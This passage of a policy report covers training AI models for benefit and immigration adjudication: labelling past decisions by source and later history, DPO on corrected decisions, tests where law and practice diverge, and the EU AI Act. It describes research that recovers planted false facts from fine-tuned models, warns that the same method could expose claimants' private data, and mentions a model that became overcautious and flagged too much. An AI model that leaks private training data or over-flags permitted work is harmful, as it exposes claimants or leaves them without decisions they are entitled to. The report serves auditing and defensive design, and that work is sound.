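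This comparison might sometimes help a model notice a real weakness. But the effect was about as large on requests that human reviewers thought the company should approve as on those they thought it should deny. Even correctly decided past cases lowered the approval rate from 55.1 percent, when the model saw no past cases, to 44.1 percent for one set and 28.7 percent for the other. An agency therefore cannot assume that accurate precedents will leave its approval rate unchanged.

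When the researchers replaced the near-copies with past cases based on another request under the same policy, the effect of switching outcomes fell from 42.7 to 9.0 points. The effect of the facts fell only from 29.0 to 22.3 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Search programs are meant to find the most similar cases, so a better search could make the recorded outcomes more influential.

This is worrying in Holt's case, because the office has refused hundreds of files like hers. If the software retrieved three of them, their outcomes could push the model towards refusal even with the court ruling in its prompt. The effect might be small if the ruling clearly settled her claim. For requests that were not close calls, switching the outcomes of the past cases changed approvals by only about 4 points, although that test used the less similar ones. But "good cause" is a vague standard,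 and many claims under it will be close.

Yao and colleagues had a checking model decide each past case again from its facts, then showed the deciding model the new outcome instead of the recorded one. To test this, they reversed a quarter of the recorded outcomes, choosing the cases that the search ranked highest. These errors shifted decisions by 40.2 points when the deciding model saw the recorded outcomes, by 16.7 when it saw none and by 4.9 to 9.8 when it saw the new ones. The results were weaker on the measure they had planned in advance, partly because the checking model made mistakes. An agency would also have to give the checking model the law, because with only the manual it would confirm every refusal that followed the manual's errors.

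Retrieval makes the influence of past decisions easier to trace. The agency can record which cases the system retrieved for a claim, remove them and run the claim again. With a fine-tuned model, it would have to train another copy without those cases.

### Which method suits which material

The table is a reasonable starting point for an agency. The evidence is weaker for the other choices than for retrieving rules, because few studies have compared the methods on agency work.

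| Material | Method to try first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes, regulations and binding rulings | Retrieval | Staff can check the source, and engineers can replace it when the law changes |
| Manuals and policy memos | Retrieval, with large enough passages to keep exceptions attached | Models apply rules more reliably from the prompt than after simple fine-tuning |
| Country notes and contact details | Retrieval, with dates | The information goes out of date quickly |
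| Restricted instructions | Retrieval, with a permission check | Everyone who uses a fine-tuned model uses the same weights |
| Staff questions matched to the right passages | Fine-tuning the embedding model | It is cheap and can improve the search |
| Letter layouts and house style | Instructions and examples in the prompt, then fine-tuning if needed | Format changes less often than rules |
| Procedures for spotting missing facts | A checklist drawn from retrieved rules | Retrieval alone did badly in Colorado |
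| Ordinary past decisions | Neither method when deciding claims, unless someone has checked the outcomes | Both methods can carry old errors into new decisions |

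## Building a corpus that separates law, guidance and practice

Before an agency trains a model on past decisions, someone has to find out which were right. The archive rarely shows this. Appeals, court rulings and quality reviews help, but they cover a small share of decisions, and a successful appeal does not always mean the original decision was wrong.

### Labelling each document

Engineers can start by labelling every document with its source, authority and dates, and with what happened to it later. The labels for the texts in Dana Holt's invented case might be as follows.

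| | Court ruling | Manual section | Refusal of a similar claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Appeals court | Agency headquarters | Adjudicator |
| Authority | Binds the agency | Binds front-line staff | Binds only the parties |
| Dates | In force since 2021 | Issued in 2015 | Decided in 2023 |
| Later history | Still good law | Contradicted by the ruling | Never appealed |

The record of what later happened to each rule or decision needs the most updating. In 2020 the Federal Circuit left open whether VA's rule on knee replacements was lawful. It invalidated the rule in 2022, according to the National Organization of Veterans' Advocates' *Statement for the Record* (2025). A corpus built in 2021 would have labelled the rule as current guidance and the refusals under it as unremarkable.

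The date of a VA decision may not show which rules applied to it, because VA has run two appeals systems side by side since February 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *The Board of Veterans' Appeals* explains that appeals filed after that month's changeover follow the new procedures, while veterans with older appeals could stay in the old system or switch. Each decision's label should therefore name the system.

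Even the Board's judges may have confused the old system's rules with the new system's. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023) presents findings from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The most common error in the new system was sending a case back to VA unnecessarily. Board officials thought judges might be applying the old rules because they believed this helped veterans.

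Vague labels also cause trouble. The National Organization of Veterans' Advocates complains that staff miss important evidence because VA files veterans' statements, advocates' briefs and medical opinions in claims folders under the same label, "Third Party Correspondence". A corpus with a large "other guidance" category would have the same weakness.

Engineers should repeat the label on every passage, because training and retrieval software both split documents into pieces. As with date labels, staff can then ask the model to answer under one label, such as binding law, though the label may not affect the answer.

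Some influences on a decision are missing from the case record, so engineers cannot label them. Gailmard and Ho (2025), in *Congressional Intervention in Agency Adjudication*, studied more than two million veterans' appeals. Among veterans who had not documented a ground for priority, an inquiry from a member of Congress doubled the chance of getting priority. They also found suggestive evidence that inquiries made a favourable result more likely. The Board of Veterans' Appeals has no explicit policy on how to note these inquiries in the case record, so engineers might not know which outcomes they affected.

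### Adding the law and deciding what to do with reasons

Statutes and rulings are short compared with an archive of past decisions. If 100,000 decisions average 2,000 words each and the relevant law runs to 200,000 words, the law makes up about 0.1 percent of the text. Engineers can repeat the law in the training data or give it more weight, but the model may still fail to apply a rule it can recite.

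Worked examples would probably help more. Lawyers could take a few hundred real files, decide them under the statute and rulings, and cite the source for each step. If the agency plans to use retrieval, each example should include the relevant law in its input, so that the model learns to apply the law it is given.

The agency also has to decide whether to keep adjudicators' reasons. Removing them stops a model from learning boilerplate, but removes the best clue to why a decision was wrong. A sensible compromise is to keep the full text for lawyers and auditors, but train only on reasons that a lawyer has checked against the file. If the reasons are unchecked, engineers can reduce the decision to its findings on each legal requirement.

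Afsharrad organised the USCIS appeals this way. For each requirement, the dataset records what the original officer found and what the appeals office found, and quotes any criticism of the officer word for word. Language models extracted this information for about $1,300. One pass read the original PDFs and another read transcripts. The two passes disagreed on at least one key field in 27.5 percent of records, and a stronger model then settled the disagreements.

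Experts checked 500 of the finished records and found them all correct and reasonable. However, the two passes agreed only 91 percent of the time on whether the appeals office disagreed with the officer, compared with 97 percent on the outcome of the appeal. An agency that wants to use disagreements between the office and the officer as labels should have people check that field first.

### What a successful appeal corrects

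An appeal can provide a corrective label, a second opinion that shows what was wrong with the first. The 12,375 decisions in Afsharrad's dataset divide as follows:

| Appeals office's view of the officer's decision | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully agreed | 5,678 | 45.9% |
| Partly disagreed | 3,650 | 29.5% |
| Fully disagreed | 1,487 | 12.0% |
| Procedural or not applicable | 1,560 | 12.6% |

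The appeals office dismissed or rejected 83.8 percent of the cases, so more than half of its disagreements must have left the refusal in place. For example, it might find that an officer wrongly rejected evidence on one requirement but that the petition failed on another. It would be a mistake to label the whole refusal as wrong in such a case.

The dataset's roughly 9,000 quoted criticisms, from 4,377 decisions, are more precise. Some are about officers who demanded evidence that the law does not require, and others are about officers who ignored evidence, such as how often other researchers had cited the petitioner. Engineers can attach each criticism to the finding it concerns. Afsharrad suggests using the criticisms to train models that detect similar errors, including those in refusals drafted by AI.

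Afsharrad also reports "reversal rates" for the offices that made the original decisions, from 36.0 percent for Vermont to 54.4 percent for California, but doesn't define the term. The appeals office fully disagreed in only 12.0 percent of all cases, so the rates probably include partial disagreement, which would bring the overall figure to 41.5 percent. The rates don't show what share of refusals were wrong, and the offices may have handled different kinds of petition.

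Veterans' appeals need similar care. In fiscal years 2019 to 2022, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims sent back all or part of more than 80 percent of the Board decisions appealed to it, according to Curda. But about three-quarters of the recorded reasons for doing so concerned inadequate explanations. In many cases, lawyers for VA and the veteran agreed to the return without a judge examining the case.

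*7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* (Hennings, 2026) cites research showing that when the court returns a case, the Board often reaches the same result with better-written reasons. Hennings is a former Board judge who now represents veterans. The court's decision in such a case is therefore evidence about the Board's explanation, but it leaves the correct result uncertain.

If a veteran loses, submits a new medical opinion and then wins, the first adjudicator may have been right on the evidence available. In fiscal year 2025, VA at least partly granted 48.2 percent of the 685,669 claims that veterans had renewed with new evidence. It granted 24.2 percent of the 283,975 claims in a separate procedure, where a senior adjudicator reviews the same evidence.

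Those 68,853 grants on unchanged evidence look like a much better source of labels. They also far outnumber the roughly 10,000 Board decisions that veterans appeal to court each year, an estimate based on the 8–9 percent appeal rate that Hennings reports. But a senior adjudicator may simply have weighed the evidence differently, and the figures do not separate such cases from those in which VA had failed to gather evidence.

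| Later history | What it suggests about the original decision | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed on the same evidence | The result was probably wrong | Pair it with the correction |
| Returned for better reasons | The explanation was inadequate | Wait for the new decision and have a lawyer check it |
| Reversed after new evidence | It may have been right at the time | Train on the new decision with the new file |
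| Upheld | One reviewer accepted the result | Keep it if the law has not changed |
| Never reviewed | Nothing | Check a random sample |

These labels can also identify unlawful refusals but very few unlawful awards. Veterans can take a Board decision to court but VA cannot, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and the USCIS appeals all began with refusals. A model trained only on successful appeals might learn to grant more claims of every kind, so engineers should include refusals that reviewers rightly upheld.

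### The Board's quality reviews

An agency can review a random sample of its own decisions so that the errors it finds don't depend on who appeals. The Board reviews a sample of its drafts this way. In fiscal year 2022, staff attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts from the new appeals system, and the Board reported an accuracy rate of 91.9 percent.

This figure measures something different from the share of cases the court returned, which was over 80 percent. The court reviewed only decisions that veterans had contested, while the attorneys reviewed a random sample and counted only errors that most of the team agreed were "undebatable".

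*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an earlier version of the programme worked. Between 2003 and 2016, the Board randomly selected 5 to 10 percent of drafts for review, so the study could compare selected cases with the rest. Across nearly 600,000 cases, review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent cases back. Internal records suggested that this was by design, because meeting the target for "accuracy" conflicted with correcting errors.

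Gailmard and Ho write more bluntly that the programme was manipulated to produce high accuracy rates. Ho worked on both studies, so they are not independent of each other, but GAO's audit also found serious weaknesses. Judges could ignore the reviewers' advice, and the Board did not track whether judges corrected errors before sending decisions to veterans. The Board had also lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined.

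"Passed quality review" is a poor label for identifying lawful decisions. A reviewer's memo that identifies a specific error is more useful, even if the judge ignored it. If an agency sets up a new review to label its corpus, the reviewers should assess each case using the law and the file, without seeing the original outcome, and their findings should not count towards anyone's performance target.

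### Turning corrections into preference pairs

Engineers can train a model to prefer a corrected decision over the wrong one it replaced. Suppose an appeals body overturns the refusal of Holt's claim and awards her $1,800. Her file and the court ruling form the input x. The award is the preferred answer, y⁺, and the refusal is the rejected one, y⁻.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on such pairs with this loss:

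L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))])

π is the probability from the model in training, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how sensitive the loss is to differences between the model and the copy.

At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training makes the award four times as likely as before and the refusal half as likely, the loss falls to about 0.595 with β at 0.1. Ordinary fine-tuning on the award would also raise the award's probability, but DPO directly lowers the refusal's probability as well.

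The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. If the award, which is the correct decision, became half as likely and the refusal an eighth as likely, the loss would still fall, even though the model would be less likely to write the award. Engineers can guard against this by adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer.

Appeal decisions are often longer and more polished than first decisions, so a model trained on pairs of the two could learn to prefer the style of the appeal decisions. Rewriting both in the same format, with the same facts, would leave the legal point as the main difference.

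Cases sent back to the Board for better reasons are risky to use as training pairs. If the Board keeps its refusal and writes a stronger explanation, training on the pair rewards a model for defending the original result more skilfully, which is post hoc justification. Engineers should use such a pair only if a lawyer has confirmed that the refusal itself was right.

Overturned decisions should otherwise stay out of the text a model learns to write. Labeling them with a warning such as "overturned" would be a form of inoculation prompting, and the model could still learn to repeat the refusals. But the agency should keep the originals in a separate archive, because auditors need them and an appeals court may later restore one.

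### Decisions that nobody reviewed

Suppose an agency has issued 100,000 decisions. Claimants appeal 5 percent, and reviewers overturn half of those. Engineers delete the 2,500 overturned decisions, which leaves 2,500 that reviewers upheld and 95,000 that nobody reviewed. The next table assumes that the upheld decisions were right.

| Error rate among unreviewed decisions | Wrong decisions left | Share of the remaining corpus |
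|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,900 | 1.9% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 9.7% |
| 50% | 47,500 | 48.7% |

If 10 percent of unappealed decisions are wrong, deleting every overturned decision would lower the share of wrong decisions in the corpus only from 12 to 9.7 percent. We cannot tell from the appeals which row is correct. The 50 percent error rate among appealed cases could be higher than the rate among the rest if people appeal mainly when they have a strong case, or lower if, as in New York, the people with the best claims are too ill or frightened to appeal.

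Appealed decisions also differ from others. *Predicting Decisions at the Board of Veterans' Appeals*, a student project by Krass, compared 287,680 Board opinions and found that those veterans appealed were on average at least 70 percent longer than those they did not. Krass also trained neural networks to predict which decisions the court would send back. The networks were right 91 to 93 percent of the time but were poor at identifying the returned decisions, with F1 scores of only 0.15 to 0.16 out of 1. They were far weaker than today's language models and were given only the first 2,000 words of each opinion.

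A random sample would give the agency a far better estimate. If lawyers decided 400 of the 95,000 cases again and found 40 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10 percent, plus or minus about 3 points, or roughly 6,700 to 12,300 wrong decisions. The sample would show whether the corpus was fit to train on, though it would not identify every wrong decision.

A successful appeal can also help engineers find and correct other wrong labels, perhaps hundreds of them. If a court overturns a refusal because nursing a dying parent is good cause, every earlier refusal that held otherwise becomes suspect. A language model could search the archive for these refusals, including those that describe the situation in different words, and lawyers could check the results.

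### Testing where law and practice diverge

As the Robodebt example showed, an average score can hide a model's failure on the few cases where practice breaks the law. An agency can therefore build a test set only from cases in which the sources disagree:

D = {x : law(x) ≠ practice(x)}

Lawyers write the answers from the statute and rulings, without consulting the agency's decisions. At least two should answer each question separately, and the agency should drop or rewrite any question they cannot agree on. Three possible cases follow.

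| Case | Mandate | Guidance | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt applies late after nursing her father | Pay $1,800 | Pay $600 | Pay nothing |
| Coles has an open warrant but kept to his parole | Keep paying | Stop | Stop |
| A claimant misses an absolute deadline | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

The last case detects a model that has merely learned to give generous answers. Testers should record which column each answer matches, because a model that answers $600 for Holt has a different fault from one that answers $0.

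Real rulings can supply more questions. *Now More Than Ever* (Hennings, 2026) describes *Hamill v. Collins*, which the Federal Circuit decided in February 2026. Under an older doctrine, VA could deny a claim without mentioning it in the decision. The court held that this doctrine was incompatible with the notice requirements of the new appeals law. Testers could write a file in which a veteran claims for a bad back and hearing loss, and VA's decision discusses only the back. Under *Hamill*, that silence does not deny the hearing loss claim, but a model trained on older decisions might treat the claim as closed.

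Engineers must keep the test cases out of training. Ideally, they would also hold back a few whole rulings and supply them only in the prompt, to see whether the model follows a ruling that contradicts what it learned in training. The same exercise can include paired cases to test for bias and files with missing facts to test whether the model decides prematurely.

The set can include only disagreements that somebody has noticed. Before May 2008, it would have missed the British detention policy unless an insider had reported it. This is another reason to have lawyers decide a random sample of old cases again, since they may find a practice that nobody had thought to test.

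### Recovering what a model learned

An outsider may want to know what an agency's model was trained on, for example whether the corpus included a withdrawn manual. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues recovered training content by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original (*Reading the Finetuning Prior*, 2026). Their method needs the probabilities that both models assign to each next word, but not the weights or the training data.

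They start both models on an almost empty prompt, such as "The" or "In", without the usual chat formatting. At each step, they choose the next word using this score:

(1 + β) log p_tuned − β log p_original

The score favours words that fine-tuning made more likely. Suppose the tuned model gives "three" and "the" a probability of 20 percent each, while the original model gives "three" 2 percent and "the" 20 percent. With β at 1, the method makes "three" ten times as likely as "the". Repeating this for hundreds of words can produce whole passages in the style of the training text.

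Brzozowski and colleagues tested the method on 20 models trained on false facts about five subjects, such as baking and drug approval. A second model summarised the output, and a grader compared the summary with the planted facts. The average grade was at least 4 out of 5 for 16 of the 20 models. A grade of 4 required recovering at least two specific details exactly. An earlier method that needs full access to the weights averaged 2.42. Three of the four weaker results came from the largest model.

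The method also exposed unintended content. An invented expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez kept appearing in the output on all five subjects because the language model that wrote the training documents had used her repeatedly. If an agency has a model expand its manual into synthetic text, an auditor could use this method to look for invented content.

An ombudsman might find traces of an unpublished policy in the same way. But these models learned a narrow set of facts from many documents, while an agency's archive covers thousands of topics. Boilerplate would probably turn up long before a rule from a single memo, so finding nothing would not prove that the rule was absent.

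The same technique could expose claimants. If it can recover an exact drug name or vote count, it might also recover a diagnosis or the details of an asylum claim. Rarity is not reliable protection, since Rodriguez appeared in only 0.5 percent of the baking documents but in 49 percent of the output on baking. Removing names may not be enough, because an unusual combination of job, illness and home town can identify someone.

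An agency should remove personal details and duplicate documents before training, and give auditors supervised access to the model's word probabilities. Public access to these probabilities would make outside audits easier but would also help anyone looking for private information.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act makes some of this work a legal duty. The Act classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to help examine asylum, visa and residence applications. Systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks can fall outside the category, unless they profile people. A tool that finds manual sections for staff might therefore be exempt from rules that apply to a tool that assesses claims.

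Article 10 of the Act covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Developers must document where the data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it, and state what it is supposed to measure. They must also look for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for its purpose. Under strict conditions, developers may use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias.

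The Act does not specify whether an unlawful decision counts as an error if the dataset records it accurately. The duty to state what the data measures helps, because an agency that presents past refusals as examples of correct decisions would have to defend that assumption, which would be difficult without checks like those above. It is less clear how Article 10 applies to an agency that adds retrieval to a general model trained by someone else. For systems developed without training a model, the article covers only the test data.

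The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these rules to such public uses from August 2, 2026, and gave high-risk systems already in use by public authorities until August 2, 2030 to comply. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the 2026 date to December 2, 2027 at the latest. An agency should check the Act's current amended text before planning around either date.

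## Which source an agency's model should follow

In the hypothetical case of Dana Holt, the law entitles her to $1,800, the manual allows $600 and the office usually pays nothing. An agency that builds a model has to decide which of these sources the model should follow, and there is a serious argument for each.

### The case for the mandate

An agency has only the powers the law gives it, so an official who withholds money that a binding ruling awards to Holt is acting without authority. The same is true of an agency that uses a model to withhold the money.

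Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, also favour the law as a standard. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) object that AI companies write most of the rules their models follow, with little public input. Legislatures make law in public, courts settle disputes about its meaning, and the standard changes whenever the law does. Kolt and colleagues treat compliance with the law as a minimum and expect other approaches to alignment to add to it.

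O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the proposal, an agent should refuse an illegal action even when it would serve the person or organisation the agent works for. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI* suggest this might be particularly important for agents that governments control.

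The main objection is that statutes and regulations are often vague. Until 2021, VA's regulation rated an unstable knee as "slight", "moderate" or "severe". A model told to ignore the manual's millimetre scale and apply only that regulation would still have had to decide where "slight" ended and "moderate" began. An adjudicator's decision about where to draw that line affects a few hundred veterans a year, while a model's could affect every veteran with a claim for an unstable knee.

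Engineers would also have to choose how the model interprets the law, which Kolt and colleagues list among the decisions developers face. The model could keep closely to a statute's words or look to its purpose. Before the court ruled on cases like Holt's, the words "good cause" would have done little to settle them. Holt should win if the purpose was to protect people who could not apply on time, but she might lose if it was to encourage prompt claims. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) calls it "value laundering" when officials hide such a choice behind a technical system.

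This objection is strong where the law is unclear, but it is no reason to pay Holt $600 once a court has ruled in her favour.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

For 40 years, US courts often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even if the judges would have read it differently. Lawyers called this *Chevron* deference, after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still consider the agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept to it. Congress can also still leave a choice to the agency, for example by telling it to do what is "reasonable". Earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron* remain in force.

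*Loper Bright* affected the legal standing of manuals less than that of regulations, because the Supreme Court had already said in 2000 that manuals did not qualify for *Chevron* deference. A model that treats every regulation as settled law is now more likely to be wrong, so engineers should record whether a court has upheld the agency's reading. Agencies also have a weaker defence when their reading is merely plausible. The district court that upheld the arrest-warrant rule in 2008 relied partly on deference, and a judge today would be less able to do that.

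However, *Loper Bright* does not settle what "good cause" means when a claim first reaches an adjudicator. *Internal Administrative Law* (Metzger and Stack, 2017) points out that courts never review most agency decisions and may review the others only years later. Until a court rules, someone at the agency has to choose an interpretation.

### The case for published guidance

Guidance leaves that choice to officials whom the public can identify. When headquarters put the millimetre scale in the manual, veterans could read it, their advocates could attack it and a court could have struck it down. None of them could easily have done so if the scale had existed only in a model's weights. Published guidance also helps adjudicators treat people alike. Under that scale, two adjudicators who each measured 7 mm of movement in a knee should have given the same rating.

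Metzger and Stack argue that an agency's internal instructions are a form of law, even though courts rarely enforce them. They build on Jerry Mashaw, whose *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983) studied Social Security disability claims. Mashaw took seriously the ideal of "bureaucratic rationality", in which an agency pursues its programme's goals accurately and at reasonable cost. He expected justice to come more from the agency's own management than from occasional review by judges.

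Metzger and Stack describe three views of how strongly a rule must bind before it counts as law. An agency could build its model on any of them.

- The manual could be one consideration among many. The model could then depart from it whenever other considerations seemed weightier, which would leave headquarters with little control.
- It could exclude all other considerations. The model would then apply the three-month cap to Holt without looking at the court ruling.
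- It could be presumptively overriding, so that the model follows it unless there is a particularly strong reason not to. Metzger and Stack think internal instructions bind lower-level officials at least this firmly.

The third option is the most sensible for a model, provided the agency specifies what counts as a strong reason. Strong reasons should include a binding ruling but not the model's own preference for another policy.

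An agency's guidance can be unlawful. In November 2014, the Secretary of Homeland Security issued memos that would have let an estimated five million immigrants qualify for relief from deportation. A district court and a federal appeals court held that the department had not followed the procedure the law required. The Supreme Court split equally in 2016, which left the appeals court's decision in place. A model that followed the memos would have granted relief the department had no lawful basis to give.

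Agencies can also apply guidance too rigidly. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), Parrillo interviewed 135 people in government, industry and advocacy groups. US agencies are supposed to consider departing from guidance when someone gives a good reason, but Parrillo found that they were sometimes inflexible, usually without bad faith. A former senior environmental official said staff might even tell a company, "You're right, but there's nothing I can do for you." Part of the reason was that companies wanted their competitors to face the same rules, and officials feared that making an exception would lead to accusations of favouritism and many more requests.

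Most of the interviews were about businesses, which can hire lawyers to ask for an exception. Holt probably cannot hire one, so a model that never departs from guidance would be harder on her than on them.

Finally, staff may ignore the guidance, as British officials did when they detained foreign prisoners under a secret policy. This objection is weaker, because a model that followed the published manual would have reached more lawful results than those officials did. However, managers might switch the model off or give it different instructions.

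### The case for practice

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) explains why written rules are not enough. Lipsky argues that the decisions and routines of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public "effectively become the public policies they carry out." These workers need discretion because many situations are too complicated for instructions, and because people want officials to respond to individual circumstances. In welfare offices, the rules were so long and changed so often that staff could apply only the most basic of them consistently.

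A model that followed only the manual would miss what these workers know. In a 1903 treatise that Metzger and Stack revive, Bruce Wyman even treated the settled habits of government departments as unwritten law. On that view, a record of past decisions is a source of law for officials.

But Lipsky also explains why it is a bad one. Staff with too many cases develop shortcuts, some of which violate agency policy, and come to believe that clients are getting the best service available. Managers may tolerate the shortcuts because the office could not cope without them. Lipsky's most serious example is police brutality, which supervisors may partly overlook so that officers remain willing to risk assault.

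An agency's past decisions cannot show which of its habits are based on knowledge. For example, an office might usually accept claims from one town without a hospital letter. The staff may know that the hospital takes six months to send letters, or they may have stopped asking because checking the letters took too long. A model trained on these decisions would learn the same pattern in either case.

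An agency can find some shortcuts by comparing decisions with workload. If staff refuse more late claims when the backlog is long, although the claims themselves have not changed, they are probably doing so to cope with the workload. Decisions based on knowing that a hospital is slow should not vary with the backlog. This test would miss a prejudice that stays the same all year, so the agency should also ask staff for their reasons. If a reason is good and lawful, headquarters can put it in the manual, where other people can check it and the model can follow it as guidance.

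### Who "the agency" is

People who want a model to be aligned with "the agency" may mean the legislature that created it, its present leaders or its staff. Whoever selects the training documents chooses among these, usually without announcing the choice. Statutes reflect the decisions of a legislature, perhaps one that sat decades ago. Manuals reflect the decisions of leaders, some of whom may have left, and past cases reflect the decisions of staff. Because past cases far outnumber statutes and manuals, an agency that trained a model on every document it had would in effect align the model with its staff.

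Caputo argues that AI could serve the legislature better than agency employees do. Employees' careers and opinions only partly fit a statute's purpose, whereas training might give a model the statute's objectives directly. Caputo concedes that an agency could align a model with the wrong objectives. Training it on a corpus of unlawful refusals would do this.

US law has recently given current leaders more power. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect some agency heads from dismissal by the president. The ruling makes it clearer who is responsible for an agency, but neither the president nor the agency head can change a statute.

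New leaders have a right to change lawful guidance, and a model trained on old decisions could obstruct them. But a model that obeys them too readily is also dangerous. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, imagines a government that wants to turn a regulator against its political opponents while appearing to obey the law. With human staff, the government would have to persuade many officers, some of whom might refuse or leak. With a language model, it could process many cases and revise each one until it passed review.

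Peterson's mathematical model divides official actions into those that are clearly permissible, clearly impermissible and contested. A law-following model should refuse the clearly impermissible ones. But clear and stable review rules also help insiders learn which contested actions will pass. Peterson finds that, past a certain point, making the system both easier to audit and more standardised can increase the risk. This result depends on Peterson's assumptions and has not been compared with a real government's record, but it suggests that an agency should log repeated attempts to get the same decision through.

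Caputo proposes requiring agencies to follow a formal procedure, as they would for other rule changes, when an update to an AI system in effect amends the rule it applies. Replacing a corpus of manuals with one of decisions could well be such an update, so the requirement would make the choice of principal more visible.

### One conflict and four responses

Ray Coles, from the invented case about arrest warrants, is a useful example because the law on his situation became clearer over time. Suppose he lives in New York in 2009. Following its manual, the agency stops his pension because of the open warrant. But the statute requires an actual violation, and his attendance sheet shows there was none. A district court has sided with the agency, and the Second Circuit will not overrule it until March 2010.

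| Response | In 2009 | After the March 2010 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the guidance | The pension stops | The pension stops, in defiance of a binding ruling |
| Follow the statute | The model drafts a decision to keep paying, which staff may not be allowed to sign | The pension continues lawfully |
| Flag the conflict | The adjudicator sees the problem, but the manual still requires her to stop the pension | The result depends on whether she acts on the warning |
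| Refer it to a named official | Someone with authority decides, and Coles waits | The official corrects the manual, but Coles should not have to wait |

Following the guidance is predictable, and in 2009 the agency could cite a court that agreed with it. But the guidance leaves Coles without money because of an allegation he can disprove. Following the statute gives the result the Second Circuit later required, but in 2009 the model would have been putting its own reading ahead of the agency's and a judge's. On another question, its reading might be worse than theirs.

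Flagging takes little effort and keeps a person in charge, but the adjudicator may have no power to act on the warning. If she sees the same warning on hundreds of files, she will probably stop reading it. The model could also flag too much, much as GPT 5.2 became overcautious in the Colorado unemployment study.

Referral sends the question to someone who can answer it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that the law requires human agents, such as employees, to follow lawful instructions within the limits of their authority. Kolt and colleagues add that an agent sometimes has a duty to ask for clarification. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms* explains that courts disagree about whether guidance may bind even junior staff. Parrillo thinks it may, as long as the public can reach a more senior official with the power to approve a departure. When a model applies a manual, the public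 likewise needs to be able to reach such an official.

Parrillo also recommends what he calls principled flexibility, in which officials who depart from guidance write down the reason, make it available and apply it to similar cases. If 2,000 people had warrants like Coles's, one written answer could settle all their cases, whereas flagging would require 2,000 separate judgements. Parrillo warns that agencies find this approach hard because evaluating requests, getting senior approval and recording reasons all take time.

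The agency must also decide what happens to Coles while he waits. Under the manual, people went without payments throughout their appeals, so a slow referral could do as much harm as a refusal. Let p be the chance that stopping the pension is unlawful, W the harm of wrongly stopping it and O the harm of wrongly paying it. If the law allows interim payments, the agency should keep paying when:

pW > (1 − p)O

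If wrongly stopping a pension does four times as much harm as wrongly paying one, the agency should keep paying whenever p is above 20 percent. The district court's ruling would have lowered p in 2009, but Coles's attendance sheet and the wording of the Act make a value below 20 percent hard to justify.

Referral was therefore the best response in 2009, with payments continuing in the meantime if possible. After the Second Circuit's ruling, the model should have followed it in New York at once and referred only the outdated manual page. Holt's case is like the second situation, so the model should draft an award of $1,800, cite the ruling and report that the manual contradicts it.

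A named official can still ignore a referral, as the Home Office officials who planned to blame any change of policy on the courts probably would have. The agency should set a deadline for answering each referral and let an appeals body or outside inspector read the log of unanswered ones.
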